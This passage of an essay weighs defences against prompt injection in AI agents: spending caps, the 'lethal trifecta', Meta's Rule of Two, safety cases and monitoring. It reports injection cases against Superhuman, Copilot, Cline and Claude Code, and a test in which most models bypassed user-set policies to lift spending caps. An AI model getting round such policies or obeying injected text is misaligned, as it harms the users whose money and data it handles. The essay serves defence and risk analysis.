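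The company still has to choose the right limits. In O'Reilly's example of a purchasing agent, the software rejects any invoice above $50,000 and refers any above $10,000 to a human. Without a limit on the total, the agent could still pay 100 invoices of $10,000 each, or $1 million, without a human check. O'Reilly also recommends limits on how often an agent can act, which would help. But an established supplier who overcharges could stay within all these limits.

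The agent must also be unable to change the limit. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps. A separate account with a small balance is safer. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), Binance's service for trading agents has no built-in loss limits and leaves users to set limits on subaccounts. A subaccount that holds $500 limits the loss to $500 if the agent cannot borrow money or transfer more in.

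The main objection to this approach is that it ignores improvements. If a better model reduced the failure rate from 10% of attacks to 0.01%, an operator who always assumed failure would keep the same cap, payment delays and extra checks. The operator can reasonably raise the cap as the evidence improves, but only to a loss they could bear if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

### Withholding one capability

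Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum identified the same three conditions for theft from an inbox, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison thinks the way to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still make an answer wrong. It recommends the mode only for people at higher risk because the mode removes some useful functions.

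In 2025 Meta proposed a broader rule, the "Rule of Two". Unless a human supervises it, an agent may do at most two of the following in a session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. Because the last item includes changes, the rule covers false payments as well as leaks.

Both rules assume that the operator knows which capabilities the agent has. Cline's sorting agent had no access to the publishing credentials, but it shared storage with an automated process that did, which gave an attacker a route to them. Superhuman's email assistant could load images from a permitted Google domain. Willison explains that, until the company fixed this, an attacker could use a single malicious email to obtain the contents of dozens of others.

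Two of Meta's three capabilities can also be enough for an attack. An agent that reads strangers' comments and edits a public website satisfies the Rule of Two if it has no access to private data, but an attacker could still use it to publish false information.

### Refusing a use

David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. This applies most clearly where one failure would be disastrous and there is no practical way to cap the damage. An example would be an agent that reads outside text and could then sign withdrawals from all of an exchange's wallets.

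Nobody has defined "tolerate", so an operator who wants to go ahead can declare the risk tolerable. It helps to ask who would bear the loss and whether anyone could reverse it. A company may risk its own $100,000, but it has less right to risk its customers' medical records, which nobody can make private again after a leak.

### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In the United Kingdom, the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce them. The developers of the email assistant might make the claim "No injection can make the assistant send private mail to an outsider", and support it like this:

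| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software sends mail only to approved addresses | A proof about the code |
| The assistant has no other way to send data | A list of its network connections, and a test of each |
| Every approved address still belongs to the intended person | A monthly check |
| The assistant cannot change the list | A review of its permissions by another team |

A critic can then challenge a particular line. The monthly check would catch a failure like ForcedLeak. None of these lines depends on the model resisting an attack. If one did, its evidence would be test results, and the critic could ask how strong the attackers in those tests were.

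The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and review it, and the writers usually want approval. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. One cause of the errors was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which the safety case should have questioned.

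### Monitoring and updating

Vassilev recommends continually testing and updating a defence instead of leaving it fixed. In NIST's announcement of his theorem, he says the aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. The operator doesn't need to know the failure rate in advance, because they expect to learn from attacks as they appear. David C adds that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give an early warning.

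But the operator has to react in time. If an attacker who has beaten Defence B works through the 1,000 accounts at 100 a day, an operator who stops the attack after one day saves 900 of them. If the attacker reaches them all within minutes, the operator saves none. In the Binance theft, the first 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left in four minutes. Binance and others eventually froze or intercepted about 45% of the stolen money, but nobody can recover a leaked document that way.

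Updates can also take a long time. Willison describes an attack, found by Håkon Måløy, that spreads from one Word document to another through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft had 144 days before Måløy published the attack, but still had no remedy for the whole class of attacks. A safeguard can also obstruct recovery. When the blogger wunderwuzzi attacked Claude Code, the model detected the intrusion in a few runs and tried to stop the malicious program, but Claude Code's auto mode blocked the command.

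Making an attack more expensive works best when the attacker has little to gain. An attacker who hopes to steal billions can pay skilled people to work on it for months.

### Different answers for email and payments

A cap suits the payment agent because the main harm it could do is lose money. The company can choose the most it is willing to lose each week, check the accounts each month and raise the limit later. With monthly checks, an attack would last at most about five weeks, so the most the company would lose through new accounts is about $10,000.

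It suits the email assistant less well, because a limit of ten messages a day doesn't help much if the first one contains the company's merger plans. Restricting where mail can go, or letting the assistant write drafts that only the user can send, gives better protection. The user then has to read the drafts, but would have had to write them without the assistant. Summaries can remain automatic if users know to check the original message before doing anything with serious consequences.

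An operator who minimises expected loss might instead let the assistant send mail freely. This could be a sound choice for a small shop whose inbox contains mostly orders, but a law firm has no reliable estimate of how likely a ruinous leak is.

### The case for using agents anyway

A company that refuses to use an agent usually gives the work to a person, who can also be deceived. The attackers fooled Binance's engineers, and Segal doubts that anyone can offer a reliable way to recognise a fake job interview. So it is unfair to expect an agent's defence to be perfect when the alternative is a fallible employee.

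People do have the advantage of differing from each other. A message that deceives one clerk may not deceive the next, and the second clerk may warn the first. A thousand copies of the same assistant share the same weaknesses. Human errors are therefore more like those of Defence A, while a model's may be more like those of Defence B. This means an agent can carry a greater risk of disaster even if it makes fewer mistakes on average.

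Caution also has costs, which incident reports don't record. If the company refused the payment agent for ten years, it would lose $2 million in savings. Even if an attacker stole the full weekly cap through new accounts every week for those ten years, the company would lose only about half as much.

Using a system is also one of the best ways to learn about it. David C recalls that attackers began using SQL injection in the 1990s and that the attacks peaked around 2010. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. That history supports learning from experience, but the breaches harmed people in the meantime. David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the pattern, and this time there may be no fix equivalent to the parameterised query.

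A company can learn with less harm to customers by starting small. If it runs Defence B on 10 accounts instead of 1,000, a failure would harm only 10 customers. But a small trial also produces little evidence, because 10 attacks would all fail about 90% of the time even under Defence A, so the company should also attack its own trial system. Irarrázaval's challenge attracted 6,000 attempts and cost $500 in model fees, although an attacker with a valuable bypass would have had little reason to reveal it there.

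### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The design did not allow for this, but each shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually accepted the damage as normal.

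Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, applied the term to AI in December 2025. In an essay that Willison quotes, he warns that companies increasingly let unreliable model outputs trigger consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, they relax their precautions or stop asking humans to check, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

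The Challenger engineers had damaged seals to examine. An operator whose agent has had no incidents may have no such evidence, but a successful attack in a test serves the same purpose. If testers can get past the defence and the operator expands its use anyway because no criminal has got past it yet, the operator is repeating the mistake Vaughan described.

Relaxing a precaution can be reasonable. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026 after comparing it with human reviewers. The comparison could have shown that the humans did better, so it was a much better reason for the change than a lack of reported incidents. The evidence was still incomplete, as Rehberger showed later that month by finding an attack that auto mode usually let through.

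Willison predicted a disaster like Challenger for the security of coding agents in 2026. If the year ends without one, that will be weak evidence against his reasoning, because a defence like B would also go most years without a disaster.

An operator can guard against this drift by deciding in advance what would justify giving an agent more authority. Before raising the payment agent's weekly cap, the company might require that attackers who have beaten similar products test the agent, and that the company's accountants detect staged thefts. A lack of thefts so far is not enough reason to raise the cap, because $2,000 a week may have been too little to attract a capable thief.
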